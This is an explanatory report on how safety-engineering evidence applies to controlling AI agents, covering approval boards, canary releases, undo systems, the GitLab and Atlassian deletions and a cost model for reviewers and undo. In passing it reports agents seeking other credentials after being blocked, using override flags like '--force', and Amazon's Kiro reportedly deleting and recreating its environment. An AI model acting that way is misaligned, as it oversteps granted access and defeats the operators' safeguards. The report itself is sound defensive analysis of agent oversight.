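Nurses and doctors sometimes prick themselves with a used needle, which can infect them with HIV or hepatitis. Hospitals can train staff to handle needles carefully, or buy needles that retract or that a shield covers after use. *Prevention of needle-stick injuries in healthcare facilities* (2015), a meta-analysis of 17 studies, compares the two approaches. A ward with 100 injuries before the change could expect roughly these numbers afterwards:

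| Measure | Injuries remaining | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 66 | 50 to 89 |
| Safety devices alone | 51 | 40 to 64 |
| Training and safety devices | 38 | 28 to 50 |

The devices did better than training, as the hierarchy predicts, but the gap is smaller than the ranking might suggest. The intervals overlap, and the comparison is indirect because the figures for each measure come largely from different hospitals. If each measure removed its usual share of injuries regardless of the other, about 34 injuries would remain (66% of 51), close to the 38 observed in the last row. Training therefore seems to remain useful after a hospital has bought the better needles.

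Cochrane's 2017 review *Devices with safety features for preventing percutaneous exposure injuries in healthcare staff* is more cautious. It covered 24 studies, 20 of them with a high risk of bias, and found inconsistent effects for most devices. The reviewers stress that this doesn't mean the devices fail. They estimate that only one to five workers in 1,000 have such an injury each year without any intervention, so a hospital with 2,000 staff would see between 2 and 10 a year, too few to tell a real improvement from chance.

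Reported injuries are also an unreliable measure. *Reducing Needle Stick Injuries in Healthcare Occupations* cites US evidence that staff fail to report more than half of all injuries from sharp objects. Training that encourages staff to report injuries could raise the count even while it prevents injuries.

Rules alone have a poor record of preventing needlestick injuries. The World Health Organization has prohibited putting the cap back on a used needle for decades, yet *Occupational Exposure Incidents Among Nursing Students* describes recapping as the most common immediate cause of these injuries in several studies. Students learn the correct method in class but may then copy experienced colleagues who do it wrong.

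### Potassium chloride on hospital wards

Hospitals give potassium chloride to patients whose potassium is low. Nurses can dilute a concentrated solution in an infusion bag, but injecting it undiluted can stop the heart. Many hospitals have therefore taken the concentrate off their wards and supply bags that are already diluted, so a nurse can't pick up the concentrate by mistake. This eliminates the hazard on the ward, although it still exists in the pharmacy.

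*Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology* describes an Israeli hospital that, until recently, kept the concentrate on every ward. The hospital stored it in separate cupboards with a sticker marking it as a high-alert drug. The sticker was an administrative control because it helped only if a nurse noticed it and acted on it.

Removing concentrated potassium is meant to prevent mistakes that are common. *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors* analyzed 440 reported potassium incidents, of which 149 involved the wrong concentration and 105 the wrong medicine. Only one of these 254 incidents led to serious harm. Removing the concentrate wouldn't prevent all of them, because a nurse can still choose a diluted bag of the wrong strength.

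These counts of reported errors don't test whether removal works, so they are much weaker evidence than the road and needle studies. A good test would be difficult because serious injuries are rare. If a hospital has one potassium death in 20 years, ten years without a death after a policy change is almost no evidence that the change worked. The case for removal therefore rests mainly on the mechanism. Companies that want to prevent an agent from deleting a database often have the same problem, because a single firm has too few disasters to compare.

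### Workarounds

People are more likely to bypass a control that gets in the way of their work. Many hospitals use barcodes to prevent medication errors. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the computer checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are correct.

*Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* cites research by Koppel and colleagues, who found 15 ways staff got around barcode medication systems and 31 causes. Some staff attached copies of patients' barcodes to their computer carts, so a nurse could scan a copy and the computer would confirm the right patient even if the nurse was at the wrong bed. Others scanned the medicines for several patients in advance and carried them all on one cart. In both cases the system recorded a successful check without verifying which patient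 received the medicine.

The causes are often practical. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* lists missing or unreadable barcodes, interruptions, poor network connections and software that doesn't fit the order in which nurses work. A stricter scanning rule wouldn't make a torn wristband readable. Codex users who switched to full access because the sandbox blocked routine work had the same kind of problem, and it is usually better to fix the problem that leads people to use a workaround.

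Koppel and colleagues' figures show that a control classed as an engineering control can still depend on the user's cooperation. They don't show that barcode systems do more harm than good, because they count types of workaround, not how often each one occurred or how many patients it harmed.

### Risk compensation

People may also respond to protection by taking more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that US safety rules for cars had not reduced road deaths overall. He suggested that better-protected drivers drove more dangerously and that some of the resulting harm fell on pedestrians.

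Later evidence on seat belts gives this theory less support. In a 2003 study of US seat belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced total road deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts encouraged careless driving. *Temporal instability and differences in injury severity between restrained and unrestrained drivers*, a newer study of speeding crashes in Thailand, still suggests that belted drivers may have been more aggressive on some roads. This is a possible explanation for a pattern in the crash data, but the study did not measure how people drove.

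Drivers on the Swedish roads probably did compensate a little. Average car speeds rose by about 2 km/h where the limit was 90 km/h, although this may be because drivers had more chances to overtake. Deaths still fell by 77%, so any added risk canceled only a small part of the benefit.

Risk compensation could be much larger with agents, because firms already give safer agents more to do. If an undo mechanism cuts the average harm from an error by 90% and the firm responds by giving its agent ten times as many tasks, the firm gets more work done but is no safer. Users might also check an agent's results less carefully if they believe they can undo anything.

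### Safety measures that cause accidents

Some protective devices create hazards of their own. Cochrane found moderate-quality evidence from four randomized trials that safety devices for intravenous lines made blood splashes 60% more frequent when the worker had to activate the device after use. Two trials of devices that activated automatically found no such increase, though that evidence was weaker.

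Accident reports can make a safety device look more dangerous than it is. *Circumstances of Percutaneous Sharps Injuries in German Healthcare Workers* found that 31.1% of the injuries in ten years of insurance data involved a device with a safety feature. As with the file deletions of July 2026, that share tells us little about risk unless we know how many of the devices in use had the feature.

A feared side effect may also not occur. Many people worried that Sweden's steel cable barriers would injure motorcyclists, but Löfqvist reports that motorcyclists' risk of death or serious injury fell by 40% to 50% on roads with the barriers.

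In software, Wayne warns that strict access rules can delay an urgent repair, and that switching to a database that never deletes anything may introduce bugs while developers learn to use it. Safety software has caused outages, and Prisma's shadow database, another safety feature, also did damage.

### How far the evidence applies to AI agents

None of these studies tested an AI agent, so applying the hierarchy to agents is an inference, and some parts of that inference are more likely to hold than others.

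The best reason to expect redesign to work at least as well for agents is that software is easy to change. Wayne observes that a hydraulic press lets a worker put a hand inside unless somebody adds a guard. In software, a dangerous operation exists only because a developer built a way to perform it, and a developer can build it differently. Löfqvist puts the cost of converting an ordinary Swedish road at £325,000 to £500,000 per kilometer. By contrast, Railway announced its new recovery window a week after the PocketOS deletion, and customers didn't have to switch it on. The Swedish results suggest that protection that doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation is very valuable.

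Behavioral controls may also deserve to rank higher for agents than for people. A nurse has to remember last year's course, whereas an agent's instructions are part of its input at every step, and a company that retrains its model improves every copy at once. Explicit instructions cut Astra's malicious actions by about 97% in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, while training alone cut needlestick injuries by 34%. The two figures measure very different things, but they are a reason not to assume that instructions work as poorly for agents as for people.

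Some controls designed for people don't work as intended with agents. Wayne considers a confirmation box weak if the user only has to type "y", because the habit of typing it in a test system carries over to production. A box that requires the database's name is stronger, since a user who expects to delete "local" will type "local" and the command will fail. This catches the mistake of running the right command in the wrong window. An agent would probably copy whatever name the box required. The name might still help by showing the agent that it has the wrong database, but only if the agent considers what the name means. An override such as "--force" is also riskier with an agent, which may find the option in an error message and use it.

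Lessons from safety engineering don't transfer simply to agents, mainly because agents are persistent and fast and can run as many copies. A car that hits a cable barrier doesn't look for a gap, but agents have searched for other credentials after meeting an obstacle, much as nurses find ways around a scanner. Agents can also keep trying for longer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a hole in a boundary, and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance. An agent's environment therefore has to withstand a search for holes as well as accidents, and engineers can't predict how well their barriers will hold from how well road barriers work against careless drivers.

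An agent's speed matters most for controls that rely on somebody noticing. If an alarm takes ten minutes to bring a person to the screen, an employee who wrongly edits one record a minute will have damaged 10 records by then, while an agent that edits five a second will have damaged 3,000. A limit on the number of changes, or an undo that covers all of them, therefore matters more for the agent.

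The effect of many copies is the most speculative of the three. Drivers make their mistakes mostly independently, so a country's hospitals receive crash victims at a fairly steady rate. Copies of one model could all make the same mistake on the same day. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a database in a given year. The expected number of losses is one a year whether the errors are independent or shared, but if they are fully shared, all 1,000 firms lose their databases at once, about once every 1,000 years. At 30 minutes each, as at PocketOS, restoring 1,000 customers one after another would take 500 hours, and a 48-hour recovery window would close long before the last customer was restored.

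## What software operations show about approval, gradual release and recovery

Software companies have sometimes broken their own live systems over the past few decades, and many have published accounts of what went wrong. These accounts are closer to an agent's work than any evidence from roads or hospitals, because the people involved were doing jobs that agents now do.

### Measuring how well a team releases software

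Companies used to have developers write a large release over several months and hand it to a separate operations team, which had to keep it running. DevOps, short for development and operations, is a way of working in which one team does both, releases small changes often and automates most of the testing. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program now at Google, surveys software teams about their results. Its best-known measures are these:

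| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | How often the team releases changes to production |
| Lead time | How long a finished change takes to reach production |
| Change failure rate | The share of releases that cause an incident or a rollback |
| Recovery time | How long the team takes to restore service after a failure |

The change failure rate is the share of releases that cause incidents. Apache DevLake's *DORA*, a guide to calculating this and related measures, gives the example of a team that makes five releases, two of which cause incidents, for a rate of 40%. This rate roughly corresponds to *p*, the chance that a task goes wrong, and recovery time is a large part of the harm each failure does.

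### Approval by people outside the team

Many large companies require a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team, to approve each release. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, used DORA's surveys to examine this practice. Teams that needed outside approval released more slowly and less often, and took longer to recover from failures, while their change failure rate was no better. The book calls such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", in a passage quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. DORA still advises against outside approval, including sign-off by senior managers.

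One plausible reason for this is that committee members know less about a change than the people who wrote it. Another is that weekly board meetings encourage teams to save up their changes. If the site goes down after a team releases 20 at once, any of the 20 could be the cause.

But a correlation in a survey can't prove that boards prevent no failures. Companies with fragile systems have more reason to set up a board, which makes boards look worse than they are. Suppose half of all companies have fragile systems, and 80% of those have a board, compared with 20% of companies with sturdy systems. Suppose also that a board really does cut the change failure rate by a third:

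| | Without a board | With a board |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile systems | 24% | 16% |
| Sturdy systems | 12% | 8% |
| Average across the survey | 14.4% | 14.4% |

The survey would show no correlation. The finding that boards cause delay is more convincing, since waiting for a meeting takes time.

The result is also weak evidence about a coding agent's approval prompts, where the person who approves a command usually set the task and answers within seconds. It applies more directly to a company that wants to send every change an agent makes to a central committee. *Accelerate* found better results among teams whose members reviewed each other's work. DORA notes that regulators often require someone other than the author to approve a change, and a teammate can meet that requirement.

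### AI use and unstable releases

In a June and July 2025 survey for DORA's report on AI, Google (2025) found that 95% of respondents relied on AI and more than 80% believed it had made them more productive, while 30% had little or no trust in the code it produced. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports that AI helped teams release more but often made their releases less stable.

Google Cloud (2025) attributes this to a bottleneck. AI speeds up coding, but teams without strong automated tests and quick feedback can't check the extra changes properly. Doubling the number of releases would double the number of incidents even at a constant failure rate, and poor checking would raise that rate. Harvey, who leads DORA's work with users, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that speed improved before stability, because companies are always under pressure to move faster.

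Some evidence suggests that the code itself was part of the problem. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that CodeRabbit, a company that sells code review software, examined 470 proposed changes to open-source projects and found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-written ones. Both findings are from 2025, when models were much weaker than they are now. They also concern AI that helps people write code, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that work in production.

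### Canary releases

A team that can't check every change thoroughly can at least limit how many users a bad one reaches. Coal miners used to carry canaries because poisonous gas affected the birds before it affected people. In a canary release, a small share of users get the new version first:

1. The team installs the new version on a few servers and leaves the old version running on the rest.
2. A load balancer, a program that distributes requests among servers, sends 1% of the traffic to the new version.
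3. Monitoring software compares the error rates of the two versions for, say, ten minutes.
4. If the new version does worse, the load balancer sends all traffic back to the old one. If not, it raises the share in stages until everyone has the new version.

Suppose a shop's website handles 1,000 requests a second, and the new version has a fault that makes one request in five fail. If the fault takes ten minutes to notice, the site receives 600,000 requests in that time. If they all go to the new version, 120,000 fail. If a canary release sends only 1% of them to the new version, 1,200 fail, which is 99% fewer.

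It has also made the decision to switch back easy to automate. If the old version fails once in 1,000 requests, the canary's 6,000 requests should produce about six errors, so 1,200 errors clearly indicate a problem.

A rarer fault could easily go undetected. If the new version fails on one extra request in 10,000, the canary will probably show at most one more error, but after the full release the same fault would cause 8,640 failures a day. A longer canary would make such faults easier to detect but would slow releases.

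Some faults also appear only under conditions that a canary doesn't create. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a fix that Microsoft released in July 2026 to the servers that handle incoming traffic for Microsoft 365. The fix had a bug that made the servers lock up under a particular kind of load, but it ran worldwide for more than three months before the bug caused trouble. A ten-minute trial would have had little chance of finding the bug.

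A canary also misses faults that produce no error. If the new version charges $5 for a $50 product, every request succeeds, and the monitoring software will flag the fault only if the team has set it to track average order value. The old and new versions also usually share a database, so if the new version deletes a table, all the shop's customers lose the data, including the 99% who never used that version.

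An agent can do its own work in the same gradual way. If it has to correct 40,000 bookings, it can change 400, let a program check them and then continue. Those 400 should be a random sample. If the agent starts with the oldest bookings and those store prices in a different format, a clean result is weak evidence that the agent will correct the rest properly.

### What breaks internet services

In *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003) studied the failure records of three large, anonymized services. They treated operators, the staff who configure and repair a service, as one of its components, which could fail just as a disk could.

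| Service | Period | Component failures | Failures that affected users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet portal | 7 months | 296 | 40 |
| Content host | 3 months | 205 | 56 |
| Service used mostly for reading | 6 months | Not recorded | 21 |

Operator error was the leading cause of failures that affected users at the portal and the content host. At the third service, network problems caused 76% of such failures. Operator errors were no more frequent than hardware and software faults, but they were more likely to affect users. When a disk broke, a spare usually took over and users never noticed. Operators, however, tended to edit files that the whole service relied on, and a spare machine couldn't help if it read the same wrong file.

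Most of the operator errors behind these failures were wrong settings, and most happened during routine maintenance, when operators were adding hardware or installing a new version. These errors often took much longer to repair than other faults. An agent that maintains servers does the same kind of work, so running several copies of a system offers little protection from the agent's mistakes either.

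Oppenheimer and colleagues then examined 40 of the portal's failures and asked what would have helped. They judged that more testing of the live system would have prevented or reduced 26 of them, better monitoring more than 10, and more spare equipment 9. These estimates may be generous, because the researchers already knew what had gone wrong. The testing they had in mind was quite simple, such as sending an email every few minutes and checking that it arrives. They thought test systems were less effective, because companies tended to set them up slightly differently from production.

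During the research, one of the services lost its entire database of failure reports. Its tape backups had been broken for a year and a half, and nobody had hurried to fix them because a second machine held a nightly copy. One evening the main disk failed, and then an operator who didn't know about the failure wiped the second machine to reinstall it.

### An undo button for operators

Brown and Patterson (2003) built an email system, described in *Undo for Operators*, that lets an operator undo almost any mistake without losing the mail that arrived afterwards. An ordinary restore from a snapshot loses that mail. Their method has three steps: rewind, repair and replay.

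Suppose an operator misconfigures a spam filter and it throws away good mail for three hours. A program in front of the mail server has been recording every request, including the messages the filter rejected. The operator rewinds the system's disks to a snapshot from before the mistake, corrects the filter, and has the system replay the recorded requests, so the good mail reaches the inboxes.

The record contains what users asked for, such as "delete this message", rather than what the server did, because the server may have made a mistake. The operator's own commands don't need recording, since the rewind removes their effects whatever they were. The method would therefore suit an agent's mistakes equally well.

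Replay can contradict what people have already seen. In the earlier example where an agent set a rental firm's December prices to zero, replay would bring back the 120 bookings that a plain restore erases. However, anyone who had booked a free December car would now owe the full price. Brown and Patterson's system detects such conflicts and lets the designer of each service decide how to handle them, for instance by sending the user an explanation.

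They tested the system with 10,000 simulated users. Recording the requests added between 62 and 484 milliseconds to a typical session and took up 0.45 gigabytes a day per 1,000 users. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, mostly because of a limitation in the storage equipment, which could do a simpler restore in eight seconds. The system replayed requests about 1.3 times as fast as they had arrived at the busiest time of day. At that speed, replaying a full day of peak traffic would take about 18 hours, so a mistake that goes unnoticed for long still takes a long time to undo.

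The tests showed that the overhead of this kind of undo was acceptable, even in 2003. They involved no human operators, so they did not show how much undo would help a tired person during an outage.

### GitLab's untested backups

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and discuss source code. On the evening of 31 January 2017, its standby database had stopped copying the main one, and an engineer tried to empty the standby and restart the copying. The engineer ran the deletion command on the main database by mistake and stopped it after a second or two, but it had already removed about 300 gigabytes.

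On paper the company had several ways to get the data back. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what its engineers found:

| Method | Condition that night |
|---|---|
| Daily backup in Amazon's cloud storage | Missing, because the backup program was the wrong version and stopped with an error each time |
| Snapshots by the cloud provider | Never switched on for the database servers |
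| Standby database | Already emptied |
| Snapshot for the staging database | Usable, and about six hours old |

The failed backups had triggered warning emails, but the receiving mail system rejected them. The regular staging snapshot was almost 24 hours old, and a newer one existed only because an engineer happened to want fresh data for a test that day.

Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the staging system used cheap, slow disks. The copy also lacked customers' webhooks, the settings that make GitLab notify other services of changes. GitLab removes these from staging to prevent tests from triggering real notifications, so it had to recover them separately. The company permanently lost about six hours of changes, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

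Nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for testing them. Afterwards GitLab began taking hourly snapshots, and it planned to put someone in charge of backups and test restores automatically. It also planned to make it more obvious which server an engineer was working on. It decided against concentrating on blocking dangerous commands, arguing that a safer delete command would prevent one kind of accident but would not help with a corrupted disk. Its stated goal was a system where "you can make mistakes but easily and quickly recover from them".

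### Atlassian's two-week restoration

Atlassian, which makes the project management software Jira, had much better backups. In April 2022 its engineers wanted to remove an outdated app from customers' sites. The team that requested the removal supplied identifiers for whole sites instead of for the app, and the deletion service accepted both kinds of identifier without warning. In 23 minutes, a script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers (Atlassian, 2022).

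The script had passed every check. Colleagues had reviewed which service it called and how, but didn't check the identifiers. A test in staging couldn't have exposed the mistake because those identifiers didn't exist there. Atlassian had started with a batch of 30 production sites, much like a canary release, and it went perfectly because the identifiers for that batch dated from before the mix-up and were correct. A trial on a few sites is good evidence about the rest only if the input for both comes from the same source.

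Monitoring raised no alarm either, because the script deleted the sites through a normal procedure. A customer reported a problem eight minutes after the script started. If the script deleted sites at a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 by then, and stopping it immediately would have saved the other two-thirds. Atlassian began its emergency response 16 minutes after the script finished.

Customers permanently lost at most the last five minutes of data before each deletion, but some waited 14 days to get their sites back. Atlassian had practiced restoring individual databases and could recover a single site, but it had never restored hundreds of sites at once. Each database also held data from other customers whose sites were still running, so engineers couldn't just load an old copy.

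Their first method created a new site for each lost one, which took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch. At that rate the job would have taken three weeks. After four days they devised a second method, which reused the old identifiers, skipped more than half of the steps and took about 12 hours per site. The deletion had also erased customers' contact details, and many customers couldn't ask for help because the support form required the address of a working site.

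Atlassian immediately blocked bulk site deletions and promised that customer data would go through soft deletion first. It also required a tested rollback plan for such deletions. It later reported that it had reduced the number of internal services able to delete anything and was preparing a delay before site deletions.

### Rehearsing and timing a recovery

Engineers set two targets for recovery. The recovery point objective is how much recent data a company can tolerate losing, and the recovery time objective is how long it can tolerate being offline. Atlassian met its one-hour target for data but missed the one for time. GitLab lost six hours of data and was down for about 18 hours.

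Neither company could have learned this from a list of its backups. GitLab would have found the empty storage within minutes if it had tried to restore the previous night's backup on any ordinary day. Atlassian needed a larger exercise, because it could learn little about restoring 883 sites from successfully restoring one. A useful rehearsal therefore has to match the worst error somebody could make, and an engineer has to time it.

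The result can also show how much an agent should be allowed to do at once. If a company finds that it can restore ten customer sites a day and can tolerate a one-day outage, it has a good reason to stop its agent from deleting more than ten sites in a day. To raise that limit safely, the company would have to restore sites faster, no matter how well the agent behaves.

### Amazon's outages and what it changed

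Amazon had two sets of incidents in which AI's role is disputed. In mid-December 2025, part of AWS, its cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* summarizes a Financial Times report, according to which engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, resolve a problem without intervention. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* adds the newspaper's claim that Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

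Amazon blamed user error. It said that someone had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions a program or person works with, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Amazon also said that the interruption affected only a cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it.

The two accounts could both be true. An agent may have chosen a destructive repair, and an overly broad role would have let it proceed. A narrower role would have stopped either the agent or a careless engineer. Amazon responded in part by requiring peer review for access to production.

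Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one in which shoppers couldn't check out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting on the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back months, but that the phrase was removed before the meeting. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

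If Amazon's version is right, a human approval step might not have helped, because a person was already making the decision, based on wrong information. Amazon also conceded that its systems had failed to contain the engineer's error, which had "broader impact than it should have".

Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that customers depend on directly, such as ordering and payments, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. The reset was meant to add "controlled friction" to changes while the company worked on longer-term safeguards. NDTV reports that engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it.

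Amazon denies having introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The denial is consistent with the reset if the two reviews applied to every change on those systems, whether or not AI helped write it. Such a rule is easier to enforce because nobody has to establish how much of a change came from a model. Amazon took a similar position in October, when Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, announced a revised guideline for its engineers that prioritizes the outcome over the choice of tools.

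A second review helps more when the reviewers work independently. If each reviewer catches half of the dangerous changes, two independent reviewers together miss a quarter, but they still miss half if the second simply trusts the first. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people had come to rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". If so, requiring a second approval would add delay and little protection.

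## Choosing controls for a particular task

A second reviewer who trusts the first adds little protection, and the same problem can arise when a company combines a reviewer with an undo mechanism. A simple model can estimate how much each control saves alone and how much the two save together.

### A model with both controls

The earlier formula for the cost of an error included an undo but no restriction. With both, it becomes

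expected loss = *n* × *p* × *m* × [*u* × *c* + (1 − *u*) × *L*].

The agent takes *n* actions, each with probability *p* of being harmful, and the restriction misses a share *m* of the harmful ones. Somebody then catches and undoes a share *u* of those missed actions in time, at a cost of *c* each. The rest cost the full loss, *L*. (The letters *u*, *c* and *L* replace the earlier *q*, *r* and *C*.)

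Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a year and one in 10,000 is harmful, so the firm can expect one harmful action a year. A harmful action costs the firm $1,000,000 unless it is undone, and undoing it costs $2,000. A reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions, and an undo mechanism reverses 95% of them in time. These figures are assumptions, though OpenAI's automated reviewer also missed about 10% of harmful actions in synthetic cases.

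| Controls | Calculation | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 × $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Reviewer only | 0.1 × $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Undo only | 0.95 × $2,000 + 0.05 × $1,000,000 | $51,900 |
| Both | 0.1 × $51,900 | $5,190 |

The undo does better than the reviewer here because it fails half as often. Its $2,000 cost hardly matters next to the full loss.

Every row contains the same *n* × *p*, so the ranking of the controls doesn't depend on it. This helps because few firms know *p*. After 10,000 actions without a harmful one, a firm can be 95% confident only that the rate of harmful actions is below about 3 in 10,000, so the loss with neither control could be anything up to about $3 million a year.

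### When both controls fail on the same action

The figure of $5,190 assumes that the actions the reviewer misses are as easy to undo as any others. If a fifth of harmful actions also destroy the means of undoing them, as the PocketOS deletion at first seemed to do, *u* falls from 95% to 76% and the expected loss with both controls rises to $24,152. With the undo alone, the expected loss rises to $241,520, more than with the reviewer alone. Keeping backups in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't reach restores the original figures and saves the firm about $19,000 a year, even with a reviewer in place.

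The reviewer and the undo mechanism can also share a weakness even when the backups are intact. Suppose 80% of harmful actions are conspicuous, such as deleting a whole table, and 20% are subtle, such as changing a few old prices. The reviewer misses 2.5% of the conspicuous actions and 40% of the subtle ones. The undo mechanism reverses all the conspicuous actions, because somebody notices them at once, but only 75% of the subtle ones.

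On average, the reviewer still misses 10% of the actions and the firm can still undo 95% of them, so testing each control separately would give the same scores as before. But four-fifths of the actions the reviewer misses are now subtle, and the firm undoes only 80% of all missed actions. The expected loss with both controls is $20,160, almost four times the original estimate. In the worst case, the reviewer misses every action that the firm later fails to undo, so the expected loss is $50,100 and the reviewer saves the firm less than $2,000.

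A firm can check for this by testing the controls together. It can plant harmful actions in a test system, see which ones the reviewer approves, and measure how many of those its staff notice and undo in time.

Multiplying the two failure rates assumes that the failures are independent. The expected losses of successive actions can be added up even if one failure makes another more likely, as Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CASEL*.

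### What the controls cost to run

The burden of reviews depends on how often they interrupt the agent. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) estimated this frequency for one approval rule. They sorted tools into five classes by how well a user could recover from their effects, then replayed 1,209 recorded runs on harmless tasks. The rule required approval unless the action was read-only or the user could restore the earlier state exactly. It would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, or 1.57 per run, covering about 22% of the agent's tool calls.

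A cruder rule, which asked before every change, would have interrupted almost as often, with 1,895 requests. Checking whether a change could be undone would therefore have spared users few prompts. One likely reason is that few tools allow an exact undo. Of 203 real tools that Waghmare and Sufi classed as not read-only, only 31 did. The recorded runs all came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and newer agents may use tools differently.

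If the firm in the example reviews 22% of its agent's actions, it has to answer 2,200 requests a year. Suppose each costs $10 in attention and delay, and that maintaining backups and testing them costs $12,000 a year. The total cost then depends heavily on how bad a full loss is:

| Controls | Running costs | Total if a full loss costs $1,000,000 | Total if a full loss costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
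| Neither | $0 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Reviewer only | $22,000 | $122,000 | $27,000 |
| Undo only | $12,000 | $63,900 | $16,400 |
| Both | $34,000 | $39,190 | $34,440 |

The firm should pay for both controls if it faces the larger loss. If it faces the smaller one, the undo alone is cheapest, because adding the reviewer would cost $22,000 a year and prevent less than $4,000 in losses.

Delay can also make a review cost more than it saves. With the larger loss, each review saves an average of $409 if the action can't be undone and $21 if it can. If the agent is repairing an outage that costs $500 a minute, a five-minute wait for approval costs $2,500, far more than either saving.

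For each tool call, CASEL, the system Zhang and colleagues designed, estimates the chance that the call is wrong and the harm it would do. It can then run the call directly, check it first, try it in a sandbox or ask a person. It picks the option with the lowest combined total of remaining risk, computing time and interruptions. In the tests, only reversible changes could go to the sandbox, and only irreversible ones with serious consequences could go to a person.

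In a simulation of 20-step tasks, 7.02% of tasks included a seriously harmful error with CASEL, compared with 14.75% when the software sent the most uncertain calls for extra scrutiny. A version of CASEL that ignored reversibility, and could only check calls or run them, did no better, at 15.53%. Much of the gap between the two versions of CASEL follows from the simulation's assumptions that a check leaves 42% of errors in place, a sandbox 15% and human approval 4%. The results are therefore evidence about where to apply scrutiny, not about how well real reviewers or sandboxes work.

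The same tests included two simpler designs. Ranking calls by probability times harm lowered the rate further, to 5.82%, but sent 12.6% of all actions to a person instead of 8.7%. Giving each task a fixed risk budget raised the rate to 11.82%, because once a task had used up its budget, the software applied its scrutiny to harmless late steps.

### Six questions about the task

Most firms can't measure *m* or *u* precisely, but they can usually tell when either will be very high or very low, and six questions help them do this.

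**Can anyone undo the effect?** Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact undo. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the user must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An audit log may meet only the first condition. If an exact undo is impossible, a cheap remedy may be good enough. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent, which can safely add an item to a cart but may need approval to place an order that is expensive to return.

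These ratings are hard to agree on. Sufi, with an AI's help, rated 148 tools and matched the project's draft rating for only 75. Sufi rated 67 of the others more pessimistically, often because of different assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it. A firm that is unsure whether it can undo an action is safer assuming that it can't. Then *u* is zero and the undo drops out of the formula, which leaves the firm to improve the restriction or limit how much one action can do. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) and *Parallax* (2026) both conclude that actions need more checking beforehand the harder they are to repair.

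**How soon will somebody notice an error?** A mistake gets harder to undo as other people build on it, even before the recovery window closes. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, merging a saved copy of a file with the current version kept a colleague's later edits if they were in a different paragraph, but a person still had to resolve overlapping edits. A firm can often catch errors sooner with a scheduled check, such as a nightly comparison of the day's prices with the previous day's.

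If data must stay secret, reading it can do the damage, and a backup is useless. The danger of an action can also depend on what came before it. Opening a web page is normally harmless, but an agent that has just read private data could include some of it in the web address. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats such requests as irreversible. It flagged the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where they could identify one, while the rule about changes flagged 18. All 11 extra cases came from web requests, so the result supports this precaution more than the whole classification.

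**Is someone attacking?** An attacker can choose the actions that a reviewer is most likely to miss, and can keep trying. A competent attacker will also target the backups, so a value of *u* based on accidents is too optimistic. Limits that don't depend on anyone's judgment, such as a closed network, deserve more weight against an attacker.

The choice of control depends partly on whether the firm can change the system the agent acts on. A firm can create branches of its own database, but it can't add a recovery window to its bank's systems. With an outside system, it can sometimes put its own software between the agent and the system, such as an outbox that delays messages, or switch to a supplier that offers an undo. Otherwise it has to restrict the agent.

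The more often a task recurs, the stronger the case for redesigning its environment, because most of the cost of redesign comes at the start, whereas supervision costs about the same for every run. If a safe test environment costs $20,000 and a careful engineer's supervision costs $100 per run, the environment pays for itself after 200 runs. A weekly task takes almost four years to reach 200 runs, and a task that runs 20 times a day takes ten days. Approval fatigue is another reason to redesign the environment for frequent tasks.

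### Five tasks

These are reasonable starting points for five common tasks:

| Task | Main consideration | Leading control | Supporting control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema migration (a change to a database's structure) | The firm controls the database and can copy it | Trial on a branch, then release by separate software | No production password for the agent |
| Mass email | Nobody can make customers forget it | Human approval of the text and the recipient list | An outbox that sends in small batches |
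| Supplier payment | Fraud is likely and errors may surface late | Fixed limits on payees and amounts | Human approval of exceptions, and a delay before payment |
| Analysis of patient records | Nobody can undo a leak | Access to the necessary fields only, with no route to outside services | A person's check of the finished report |
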